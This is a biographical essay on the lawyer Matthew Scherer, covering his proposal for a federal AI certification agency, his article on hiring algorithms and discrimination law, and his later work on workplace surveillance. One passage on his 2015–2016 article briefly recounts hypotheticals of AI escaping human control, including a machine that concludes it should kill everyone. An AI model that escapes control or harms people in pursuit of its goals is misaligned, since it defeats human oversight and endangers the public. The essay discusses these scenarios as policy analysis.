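# Matthew U. Scherer: from employment lawyer to AI policy advocate

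## Early career and the 2016 proposal for a federal AI safety agency

Matthew U. Scherer is an American lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2016, while practising employment law in Portland, Oregon, he published a proposal for a federal agency that would certify the safety of AI systems. Most of his later work deals with the software that employers use to hire, monitor and dismiss people.

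Scherer began his career as a judicial clerk and county prosecutor. By 2016 he had joined Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan, where he practised employment law. By May 2018 he was at Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers. Around 2021 he moved to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. By May 2026 he was a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank.

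According to his Open Markets Institute staff biography, Scherer has a master's in education policy from the University of Pennsylvania and a law degree from Georgetown University, where he was editor-in-chief of *The Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. He spent four years in clerkships. In a 2018 talk that the Atlanta Fed transcribed, he joked that after one more year the profession would have written him off as a practising lawyer.

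Scherer's interest in AI began with public warnings by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology (Conn, 2016). He had just left the public sector for employment law, and he later told the podcast Pondering AI that he wrote and spoke about AI in those years "pretty much as a hobby". In a post on his occasional blog, Law and AI, Scherer (2016) argued that when a weapon operates without human direction, it is quite possible that nobody will be held legally responsible for even a gravely illegal attack.

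### Why AI is hard to regulate

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) was posted to SSRN, an online repository for research papers, in May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it the following spring. The published version (Scherer, 2016) starts from the legal scholar Peter Huber's idea of a "public risk", a threat to health or safety that comes from central or mass production, spreads widely, and is mostly beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to it. People can't avoid such risks, which include nuclear power and industrial pollution, by being careful, so they look to the law. Scherer expects AI to create many public risks, and he thinks the law's usual tools are poorly suited to AI both before and after harm occurs.

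After harm has occurred, tort law makes people pay for injuries they caused, but courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for what they could not have foreseen. Scherer's example of an unforeseen result comes from C-Path, a machine learning program for cancer pathology. It found that the tissue around a breast tumour predicted the patient's outlook better than the tumour cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. A system that keeps learning after its sale raises a harder problem, because its behaviour then depends partly on experiences its maker never controlled. A court might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the maker from liability. Scherer points out that designers want unexpected solutions, so the victim may end up with nobody to sue even though the designers intended the system to be unpredictable in general, because they did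 not foresee its particular acts.

Scherer also worries about loss of control. He distinguishes a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where no human can.

Scherer also discusses existential risk in the proposal. He repeats an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a machine built to minimise human suffering concludes that it should kill everyone. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how a machine might understand its makers' intentions but be indifferent to them. He reports that a growing number of academics, entrepreneurs and futurists fear that stronger AI could escape all human control and threaten humanity's survival. He endorses very little of this himself. He writes that if such systems prove to be more than a theoretical possibility, the law would have to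 address them in advance. But ordinary systems also pose control problems, as the trading algorithms behind the "flash crash" of 2010 did. His case for regulation therefore does not depend on existential risk, which he would reject outright by 2026. The vocabulary of existential risk still influenced his model statute, whose stated purpose is to keep AI "susceptible to human control" and "aligned with human interests".

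Acting before harm runs into the way people build AI. Scherer names four features of the work:

- It is *discreet*: it needs little visible infrastructure, so a contributor can work from a dorm room.
- It is *diffuse*: the contributors may live in different countries and belong to no common organisation.
- It is *discrete*: people can make the components at different times and places without coordinating, or even knowing what the parts will end up in.
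- It is *opaque*: outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works.

Scherer uses scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code, as an example. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes. On a single day that month, nine people in Switzerland, France, the United States, India and undisclosed locations made nineteen changes. Cars are also complex, with about 30,000 parts, but mechanics know how those parts fit together.

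In a commentary on Scherer's article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, one writer doubted that the difficulty of defining AI, which Scherer discusses at length, is much of an obstacle, since governments already regulate "energy" and "medicine" without precise definitions. The writer also considered foreseeability a lesser problem, because some forms of legal liability do not depend on it, and worried more about diffuseness and opacity. This assessment seems right, and Scherer partly agrees. He calls many of the problems gaps that lawmakers could fill, and his own proposal relies on liability that does not require foreseeability.

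Before proposing anything, Scherer asks which institution should do which job, a question he found nobody had yet examined for AI. Legislators are elected, so they have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear or whether police and soldiers may hand certain decisions to machines. But they know little about the technology and learn about it from lobbyists and brief hearings. Agencies can hire specialists, run their own investigations and act before anyone gets hurt. Scherer concedes that this advantage shrinks when a technology is new, because the few people who understand it earn more in industry and experts on current AI may misjudge future systems.

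Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case but bad at judging a technology as a whole. A financial program that made one terrible investment may have enriched its owner overall, but no jury will hear about its good years because nobody sues over them. Lawyers also choose cases for the likely payout and can find a credentialed expert to testify to almost anything. Scherer, a former clerk, told his Atlanta audience that these incentives were his biggest pet peeve about the American legal system.

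### How AIDA would work

Under Scherer's model statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), Congress would set the purpose of regulation and create an independent agency to write the rules and certify AI systems. The agency would also define AI, but Congress would have to ratify the definition because it determines the scope of the agency's power. Courts would decide individual claims.

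A developer would first test its system in a closed environment under agency rules, which Scherer suggests might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots that can handle physical objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm however careful it was, would not apply to testing that followed the rules. The developer would then apply for a certificate and submit the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment used in testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and judge the system against published standards, which might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and the means of human control. They could limit a certificate to particular settings. New versions of a certified system would go through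 a shorter review, similar to the one for generic drugs.

Certification would be voluntary, and uncertified AI would stay legal. The pressure to seek a certificate would come from what happens after an accident. In an invented example, a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, who suffers $1 million in losses. One company developed the robot, a distributor sold it, and a grocery chain operates it.

Suppose first that the robot holds a certificate. The pedestrian must prove negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If she shows that the developer ignored reports of braking failures, the developer owes her $1 million, and the agency must publish a report on the case like those that follow aviation accidents. If everyone was careful and the robot did something unexpected, she gets nothing. AIDA's compensation fund pays only plaintiffs who have won their case, and only when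 all the companies involved are insolvent, so it would not help her. If she had won and the three companies were insolvent and could pay only $200,000 between them, she could claim the remaining $800,000 from the agency.

If the product is uncertified, she does not have to prove carelessness. Liability is also joint and several, so she can collect the full $1 million from any one of the companies, and will presumably choose the grocery chain if it has the most money. The grocer must then pursue the others for their shares. If a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 10 percent to the distributor, the grocer recovers $700,000 and is left paying $300,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the grocer may be left paying $900,000. This risk is supposed to make shops and operators examine an uncertified product carefully before they sell or use it.

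Now suppose the developer obtained a certificate and the distributor later altered the software to make the robot faster. Before trial, a judge would hold a hearing to determine whether the robot still matched the certified version and, if not, at what point it was changed. Companies that sold the robot before the change would be liable only for negligence, while the company that made the change and any later sellers would be strictly liable. The pedestrian could therefore recover from the distributor or the grocer without proving fault, even though the grocer altered nothing, but to recover from the developer she would have to prove it was careless. Scherer adds that a developer might lose its protection if it sold to a distributor without a licence agreement forbidding modifications.

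Suppose the developer expects ten such accidents a year and expects to pay for all of them if its robots are uncertified. If victims could prove negligence in only three, certification would cut its annual bill from $10 million to $3 million. The developer should apply as long as testing, delay and disclosing its code would cost less than $7 million a year.

AIDA has two weak points. The first is that a certified robot may do something unforeseeable even though its developer was careful. Scherer had warned that victims of learning systems might find no one to hold responsible, and AIDA leaves victims of certified systems in roughly that position. A fund that also paid when nobody was negligent would have closed this gap. The second is that a company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, whether the accident costs $100 million or a thousand times that, so liability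 does less to deter the worst accidents. Joint and several liability brings in more defendants but doesn't remove the limit. Scherer seems to have seen this, since he allows in his conclusion that a true catastrophic risk might call for something like the approval process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a drug off the market until the agency is satisfied.

### The 2018 exchange with Greg Scopino

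Scherer, by then working at Littler, presented the proposal at an Atlanta Fed conference in May 2018. His respondent was Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, who spoke for himself, not the agency. Scopino was a friendly critic who had argued in his own writing for applying tort law to trading algorithms and had praised the idea of certifying them. His objections came mostly from having seen a regulator try something similar.

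The CFTC had proposed a repository for the source code of trading algorithms, and Scopino said the industry reacted with something closer to anger than pushback. Some of the complaints were fair. The code was proprietary, hackers had breached federal systems before, and an economist who studied a firm's algorithm might be working for its competitor a month later. It was also unclear whether the agency could understand the code. AIDA would require the same disclosure from every applicant. Scherer can answer that his scheme is voluntary and offers legal protection in exchange for the code, unlike the CFTC's plan as Scopino described it. That helps with the industry's anger but doesn't address the concerns about staffing or security.

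Scopino also doubted that finance needed a new AI regulator, because financial regulators were already becoming AI regulators. He cited *CFTC v. Vartuli*, a 2000 case about Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell futures. Its sellers advertised that it had turned $2,500 into $130,000, while customers complained of losses. Legally, the seller counted as a commodity trading adviser because of what the software did, and no one had to define artificial intelligence. This is probably the best argument against a single AI agency, at least in fields that already have a capable regulator.

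He thought tort law was widely useful but could not sensibly set a bank's capital levels or decide who sits on the board of an exchange. He relayed an argument by Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, that in complex markets some error is unavoidable and people who behave reasonably can still cause enormous losses. This bears directly on AIDA's certified systems, where people who behave reasonably are not liable.

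Scherer defended the scheme only mildly, saying he had proposed it more to start a conversation than because he was confident it was right. He used medicines to show that regulators can manage products nobody fully understands (doctors were using the smallpox vaccine before anyone knew what a virus was). He then asked whether AI needed an FDA-type system and answered, "Absolutely not," although the article had left open that possibility for catastrophic risks.

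By then he was more interested in two opposing trends. Some economic activity was spreading out across the internet while a few technology companies grew enormous, and a remedy for one trend tends to work poorly on the other. In an interview the year before (Conn, 2017, *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*), he had been hopeful that the largest AI companies might write useful rules for themselves, despite the poor record of self-regulation elsewhere. In Atlanta he still saw some promise in self-regulation, but said industry standards usually end up either weak or unenforced.

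Scherer now suggested crowdsourced oversight. Companies would publish enough about their systems for outsiders to assess the risks, and users, competitors and members of the public would report problems to the government. He took the idea from REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, and compared the process to Wikipedia. A version called "AI sunshine laws" already appears at the end of the 2016 article, among the alternatives to AIDA. It would reach scattered developers better than an agency with a fixed staff could. But Scopino's story about the CFTC is an even stronger objection to this approach than to AIDA, since firms that would not trust a regulator with their code are unlikely to show it to their competitors. Scherer accepted that companies would suffer some loss of intellectual property and security, but guessed that most would prefer this to waiting for Congress to overreact.

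### The bargain in California, 2025–2026

AIDA never became a bill in Congress. The closest thing to its exchange of certification for protection from liability was California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which private bodies approved by the state attorney general would certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would be a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

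SB 813 was more generous than AIDA to both certified and uncertified developers. Under AIDA, a certified developer is still liable for negligence, and an uncertified one faces strict liability. Under SB 813, the certified developer of the delivery robot would have owed the pedestrian nothing, even if she proved that it had ignored the braking failures, and an uncertified developer would have faced only the ordinary law. The committee's analysis objected that immunity removes the reason to be careful and leaves injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that the certifying bodies would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of them. The objection to immunity has much less force against AIDA, which keeps the duty of care, so Scherer's design looks better by comparison.

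The committee nonetheless passed the bill 10–0. It stalled later that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different form of legal protection for participating companies. By January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill called for a state commission on AI standards and safety. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as law from 9 September. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary system of independent assessments that takes effect on 1 January, with rules on the assessors' expertise and independence. It does not mention protection from lawsuits. On that description, California has kept the independent assessments but dropped the legal protection that was meant to attract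 companies.

Scherer's premise that people can build dangerous AI unseen has held up only in part. The most capable models of late 2026 come from a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and training one takes large data centres that are hard to conceal. Scherer partly foresaw this. In his article, he cited Google's $500 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and reasoned that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. He thought this would make regulation easier, because agencies had developed to deal with big, visible firms.

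The premise is more accurate after a model's release. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that training produces, and anyone in the world can then download and alter the model. AIDA has a rule for modified systems, but strict liability is of little use against an anonymous programmer abroad. Scherer wrote the scheme for AI in commercial sale or use, and it is unclear how much it would require of someone who gives a model away.

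## Employment law at Littler Mendelson and the article on hiring algorithms

Littler Mendelson describes itself on its *AI and Technology* page as the world's largest employment and labour law firm representing management. It helps employers choose AI tools, speaks for them when governments write new rules, and defends them when workers sue. Scherer joined between 2016 and May 2018, and by 2019 his title was analytics associate. He told Pondering AI that the firm's offer let him combine employment law with his interest in AI.

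Most of what is public from these years is Scherer's writing and talks. He and Aaron Crews wrote *Using AI to Improve Hiring Legally and Ethically* for HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication. In November 2019, Scherer presented *Data-Driven Hiring* to an association of rehabilitation professionals. He wrote in his slides that hiring software is attractive partly because machines "can't be bigots" and never get lazy. He also warned that software that learns from biased managers' decisions will repeat the bias, and that employers have no data on how the people they rejected would have performed.

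Scherer's main work at the firm was *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), which he wrote with Allan King and Marko Mrkonich, both shareholders at Littler, and published in volume 71 of the *South Carolina Law Review*. The article is about automated employment decision tools, software that scores, ranks or screens applicants or workers. A typical tool uses past employees' records and performance ratings to learn which attributes go with high ratings, then scores new applicants on those attributes.

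### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate treatment. Refusing to hire women is a clear example.

The Supreme Court recognized a second kind of discrimination, disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paid departments to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. The requirements didn't mention race, but they excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers, many of whom had gone to inferior segregated schools. A lower court had sided with the company because nobody had proved a racist motive. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer can't use a neutral-looking practice that excludes Black workers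 unless the practice relates to job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court set out the steps of such a case. The worker must show that a test selects people in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicants. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying another method that would meet the employer's needs with less racial effect. Albemarle tried to defend its tests by showing that the scores matched supervisors' ratings. The Court found this evidence inadequate because there was no way to tell what the supervisors had been rating.

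An employer that notices a disparate impact may break the law by correcting it. New Haven did so in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Seventy-seven firefighters took a promotion exam and 34 of them were Black or Hispanic, but all ten who scored high enough for promotion were white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had passed then sued, and the Court held that discarding the results because of the high scorers' race was itself disparate treatment. To discard them lawfully, the city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The Court still allowed employers to consider fairness to all races while designing a test.

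### Why rules from the 1970s fit badly

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines, which set out how employers can show that a test is job-related. The agencies were thinking of written tests. People who write a test include a question because they have some reason to think it matters for the job, whereas a machine learning tool can rely on a correlation alone.

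King and Mrkonich (2016), in *"Big Data" and the Risk of Employment Discrimination*, had already described a recruiting company that found that liking a particular Japanese manga site predicted strong programming skills. Reading manga doesn't make someone a better programmer, so an employer that rejected applicants for not liking the site would struggle to argue that the criterion was job-related. The correlation might also disappear once another site became popular.

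Scherer and colleagues describe how such correlations can become discriminatory. If the best current employees are mostly of one race and share a taste in music, the software may learn to favor people who like that music. Deleting race and sex from the data is not enough, because the software might infer an applicant's sex from height, weight, college and recent clothing purchases. At the time, no court had decided whether this would count as disparate treatment or disparate impact. With deep learning, even the designers may be unable to trace which attributes produced a gap.

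The employer's defence is a validation study, which can take years and begins with experts working out what the job requires. Good measures of performance are also scarce. The article's example is a prosecutor's office (Scherer had worked in one), where win rates are easy to count but the best lawyers may take the hardest cases and lose more often.

An employer that relies on managers' judgement avoids much of this work and leaves less evidence for a lawsuit. After *Griggs*, many companies gave up formal tests for that reason, and the authors feared the law would also deter employers from using software.

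### Two tests that disagree

The Court in *Albemarle* never said how large a "significantly different" gap has to be. The Guidelines use the four-fifths rule: if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. According to Scherer and colleagues, courts have generally avoided this rule in favour of statistical significance, which depends on how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard deviations, which chance exceeds about one time in twenty. People who build software often treat the four-fifths rule as the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls it the dominant legal test in the United States.

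Imagine a retailer with 50,000 male and 50,000 female applicants. It hires 10 percent of the men and 9.5 percent of the women. The ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The significance test divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce. With an overall hiring rate of 9.75 percent, this gives

z = (0.10 − 0.095) / √(0.0975 × 0.9025 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000)) ≈ 2.7

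The gap is therefore statistically significant. A small firm with 20 applicants of each sex might hire ten men and seven women. The ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 1, so the gap could easily be chance. If the firm had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.8 and the firm would have passed.

The Guidelines allow exceptions for small gaps that are statistically significant and for large gaps that rest on small numbers, but contain no guidance for cases where the two tests conflict. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests for police officers, a federal appeals court held that the four-fifths rule cannot override a statistically significant result. Under that approach, the retailer would have to defend its software, but the small firm probably wouldn't.

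### The three proposals

Scherer and colleagues would replace the significance test with a test of reasonableness. A court would consider statistical significance along with other factors, such as the size of the gap and the number of applicants, and decide whether a reasonable person could conclude that the tool systematically disadvantages a group. Under this test, the retailer would probably not have to validate its software.

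The authors are right that statistical significance is a poor measure of how much a gap matters. It mostly indicates how confident one can be that a gap exists, and with enough applicants almost any gap will be significant. But a small percentage gap can still affect many people. The retailer, for example, hired 250 fewer women than men. The court in *Jones* also considered requiring "practical" significance but decided that judges couldn't apply such a requirement predictably. A reasonableness test would also be hard to apply predictably, and the authors accept that it would sacrifice some certainty.

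The second proposal would let employers make their tools fairer without committing disparate treatment. One permitted method, differential validation, adjusts a tool during design until it predicts performance about equally well for every group. In support, the article cites *United States v. City of Erie* (2005), a case about a police fitness test that required seventeen push-ups. An expert testified that a woman who did as many push-ups as a man would probably do better at the job than he would. The court said that different requirements for men and women could therefore amount to the same standard. A tool that predicts equally well for both sexes may still select more men if men have had more chances to gain relevant experience.

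The other permitted method comes from Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh. A second program, called an adversary, tries to predict each applicant's race or sex from the hiring tool's representation of the data. When it predicts correctly, the training process penalises the hiring tool, which gradually puts less weight on the attributes that made the prediction possible. Eventually the tool's results should be statistically independent of race or sex.

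The authors are more cautious about directly programming the software to keep every group's selection rate at least four-fifths of the highest. They would like courts to allow this at the design stage, but they call it a "treacherous harbor" because equal selection rates are then the explicit goal. This differs less than they suggest from the supposedly safe method, which makes a tool's decisions independent of sex. If such a tool selects 10 percent of the men, it must also select 10 percent of the women, which is more equality than the four-fifths rule requires. The authors reply that equal rates are only a side effect of the safe method. But in *Ricci*, New Haven also had another aim, avoiding a lawsuit, and the Court still judged the city by what it did.

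Under the third proposal, a tool would be valid if it measured the job functions that a proper job analysis identifies as important. The idea of "essential functions" comes from the Americans with Disabilities Act. Reading simple instructions, for example, is essential to a machine operator's job, even if it takes up very little of the day. Software could reject applicants who seem unable to perform an essential function, but it could use other important functions only to score or rank them. Courts would defer somewhat to the employer's view of which functions matter and how much weight each deserves.

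The proposal also changes the last step of *Albemarle*. A plaintiff who found a less discriminatory model could win only by showing that the employer had considered it and rejected it. Otherwise the discovery would bind the employer only in future. The authors reason that training usually finds a good model but not the best possible one, so a plaintiff with enough computing time might always find something better.

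This is the weakest part of the article. An employer that never looks for a fairer model can't have rejected one, so the rule rewards it for not looking. The authors would still allow a claim if the employer avoided the search in order to discriminate, but the worker would then have to prove intent, which *Griggs* had made unnecessary. The Guidelines, by contrast, require employers to investigate alternatives. A search would often find a fairer model. King and Mrkonich themselves pointed out in 2016 that large data sets usually yield many models of nearly equal accuracy, with slightly different effects on protected groups.

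### The employers' good intentions

The article assumes that most employers "very much want to improve diversity and inclusion" and that the law should encourage tools that help them do so. The evidence is mainly the authors' own experience, with some surveys of executives and directors. Since all three worked for a firm that represents employers, this is a rather selective sample. The article does not always side with employers, though. It rejects abolishing disparate impact and argues that an employer can't escape a disparate-treatment claim by pointing out that software has no intentions, since courts already hold employers liable for uncritically following a biased subordinate's advice.

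Ifeoma Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, starts from nearly the opposite premise, that bias in hiring comes largely from the law's long deference to employers, including its tolerance of vague criteria such as "cultural fit". She describes how Amazon's engineers built 500 models to search past candidates' résumés for some 50,000 terms. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Ajunwa would treat an employer's failure to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact as initial evidence of intent to discriminate.

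Her rule is better on this point than the "considered and rejected" test because it gives employers a reason to look for problems. But *Ricci* may limit how an employer can close a gap it finds after deployment. A duty to audit would work best if the law also gave employers room to make corrections, as Scherer and his co-authors wanted.

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, doubts that employers need a special exemption for all such corrections. Some scholars assume that taking race into account to remove bias against Black applicants discriminates against white applicants, so they try to justify it under affirmative action law, which has strict requirements. Kim objects that this assumption treats the uncorrected algorithm as a neutral measure of merit, when it reflects its makers' choices. If she is right, Scherer and his co-authors conceded too much by describing some design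 choices as a safe harbor from liability.

Scherer himself later abandoned the article's optimism and argued that employers are not ready to automate hiring.

### The law since 2025

For a time, the EEOC took a position close to the article's test. Its May 2023 guidance on AI and Title VII warned that employers might be liable if they considered a less discriminatory algorithm during development and failed to adopt it. Scherer, by then at CDT, included the guidance in a talk to Oregon lawyers, *Employment Law Issues with Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

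The EEOC took the guidance down in January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. That April Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC later told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own suits. But a rejected applicant usually can't see how a tool treated everyone else, whereas a federal investigator could have demanded the data.

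In the most important private suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools, and all had rejected him. King and Mrkonich had written in 2016 that Title VII covers employers and employment agencies but not the developers of tests. But in 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent.

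In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The case is a collective action, which people must choose to join, although JD Supra, a legal commentary site, described it as a class action. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

The case also bears on the article's complaint about statistics. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. With that many applications, a trivial difference between older and younger applicants could be statistically significant. But the federal age discrimination law has a separate defence for employers who relied on a reasonable factor other than age, so a ruling on Mobley's age claim may not settle what Title VII requires for gaps between races or sexes.

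## Workers' rights and technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology

Scherer left Littler for CDT in 2021, probably early in the year. He told Pondering AI in 2024 that after a few years at a firm representing large companies, he had felt "the itch to do something more socially beneficial".

CDT, founded in 1994 and based in Washington, D.C., campaigns for privacy and civil rights in the use of technology. By July 2021 Scherer was its senior policy counsel for worker privacy, according to *Op-ed* (2021), a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. His title later became senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology. He wrote reports, testified to legislators and negotiated over state bills, mostly about software that screens job applicants and software that monitors people at work.

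### Bossware

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, popularised the word "bossware" in 2020 for programs that monitor remote workers' computers and phones. In *Warning*, a report for CDT, Scherer (2021) extended the term to the devices that employers use in warehouses, factories and vehicles. A warehouse scanner shows a worker which item to fetch next and records how long each one takes. Management software compares the worker's pace with a target and may issue a warning or dismissal, sometimes without human review. Time Doctor, a program for monitoring remote workers, takes periodic screenshots of their computers. Workers may delete a screenshot, but the software then deducts the time from their hours, which Scherer thought probably broke federal wage law.

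The report is mainly about health. Software that counts a pause as "time off task" discourages people from resting or using the toilet, and a faster pace with fewer breaks makes repetitive motion injuries more likely. Scherer also worried about job strain, meaning high demands combined with little control over one's work, which researchers have linked to depression, ulcers and heart disease. He quoted Amazon workers who had spoken to The Verge. One described a device that shines a light on the next item, which removed the "micro rests" he used to get while looking for it. Another damaged two discs in his back after one supervisor told him to bend his knees when lifting and a second told him to speed up.

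Federal law covered little of this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to let workers use the toilet, but it had no standards for work pace, repetitive motion or job strain. It also did not enforce its rules in home offices. Disabled workers had better protection because employers must make reasonable accommodations, which can include extra breaks. Scherer wanted OSHA to write standards for rest breaks, work pace and job strain.

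In *Warning*, an op-ed in The Hill about the report, Scherer described a citation that Washington State had issued to Amazon that year over a warehouse in DuPont. The citation was possibly the first in the country to connect a safety violation to automated productivity targets. Brown and Scherer pointed out in *Our Bosses Are Spying On Us* that the alleged hazard had nothing to do with heavy equipment or the building. Scherer thought the $7,000 fine was unlikely to change anything at Amazon.

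The evidence for the report's central claim was suggestive but incomplete. Most of the extensive research on job strain isn't about bossware, and the accounts from warehouses came from journalists' interviews. Scherer admitted in the op-ed that nobody had good data on how many companies used these tools, and in the report he asked the federal institute for occupational safety research to study their effects.

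By October 2023 Scherer had a general test for workplace surveillance, which he presented to two committees of the New York State Assembly. In *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace*, he proposed that employers should have to have a legitimate and important purpose, use a system narrowly tailored to that purpose, and show that the benefits outweigh the risks to workers. The second condition is close to what privacy lawyers call data minimisation, which means collecting only what the purpose requires. A camera system that spots a hazard on a factory floor and alerts the people nearby would probably pass. A system that records every conversation to prevent harassment would probably fail, since employers have less intrusive ways to prevent it.

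Scherer doesn't think a worker's consent should be enough to justify monitoring. American employers can monitor workers quite freely with their consent, and someone who needs the job will usually agree. He prefers what he describes as the European view, that employers have so much more power than workers that voluntary consent is close to impossible, except perhaps for union members. He would prohibit some data collection altogether, such as monitoring that reveals a disability or predicts who might join a union.

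He also expects employers to find new uses for data they already have. Call centres used to record calls so supervisors could play them back. Some now use software that monitors calls live and prompts employees to show more empathy.

### The case against automated hiring

Scherer told the Assembly committees that "automated hiring" is a misleading name, a point he took from Ajunwa. Employers use the software to decide which applicants not to consider, and rarely to pick the best candidate. He said the tools are rarely designed to measure whether the excluded applicants can do the job.

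He asked New York to follow civil rights standards that CDT and other groups had adopted in 2022. Employers would have to link every selection tool to the essential functions of the job, audit it before and during use, and choose the least discriminatory method available. The standards would also prohibit personality tests and facial analysis. The article he wrote at Littler already included the link to essential functions but not the duty to look for a fairer method, which is a much better rule than the article's "considered and rejected" test.

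In the Pondering AI interview, he went further and argued that most hiring is unsuitable for automation. Employers can't say precisely what makes someone good at most jobs, and in his view they shouldn't automate a choice when they can't measure what they are choosing for. He made an exception for jobs like transcription, where speed and accuracy are nearly all that matters and a typing test measures both.

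His favourite illustration is the basketball draft, where professional teams know far more about the candidates than an employer hiring an office manager does. The players have spent years doing almost exactly the job they are being considered for, with statistics for every game, and the teams also interview them and test them physically. The teams still usually fail to pick the best player available, partly because nobody can measure how a player will get on with new teammates or whether he will keep improving.

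The example is good evidence that performance is hard to predict, but it doesn't favour human judgement over software, because people make the draft picks. Jobs that are hard to measure are a problem for recruiters too. Scherer answers that a recruiter at least has common sense, and might see the value of an unusual background that a program has never encountered. This was a fair criticism of software that looks for keywords or scores fixed answers, but it is less convincing against current language models, which can read an unfamiliar career history and explain why it might suit the job.

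His argument about scale is stronger. A bad program can reject everyone who applies, possibly at hundreds of companies, while a bad recruiter can read only a limited number of résumés. Scherer also distrusts vendors' public promises that a human will check the results. He said vendors tell employers in sales pitches that they can manage with fewer staff.

### Does software choose worse than people?

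Scherer claimed in the interview that AI is "generally no better and is often worse than humans" at employment decisions. The largest recent experiment, reported in Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), gives this claim little support, although it tested interviews and left the decisions to people. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then read or listened to the results and decided whom to hire. Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be employed there a month later. The last two figures are nearly equal, so the extra recruits seem to have been about as likely to stay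 as the others. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI.

*Discretion in Hiring*, an older study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), examines the hiring decision more directly. It followed 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and the more often they did, the sooner their hires tended to leave.

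The evidence on bias is better for Scherer. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates whose names suggested different races and sexes. Simple instructions not to discriminate worked until the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. But they reduced the gaps to very low levels by altering how the models internally processed race and sex, so Scherer's view that such bias is "fundamentally not resolvable" looks too strong.

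In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested whether human oversight helps. They had 528 people choose candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time.

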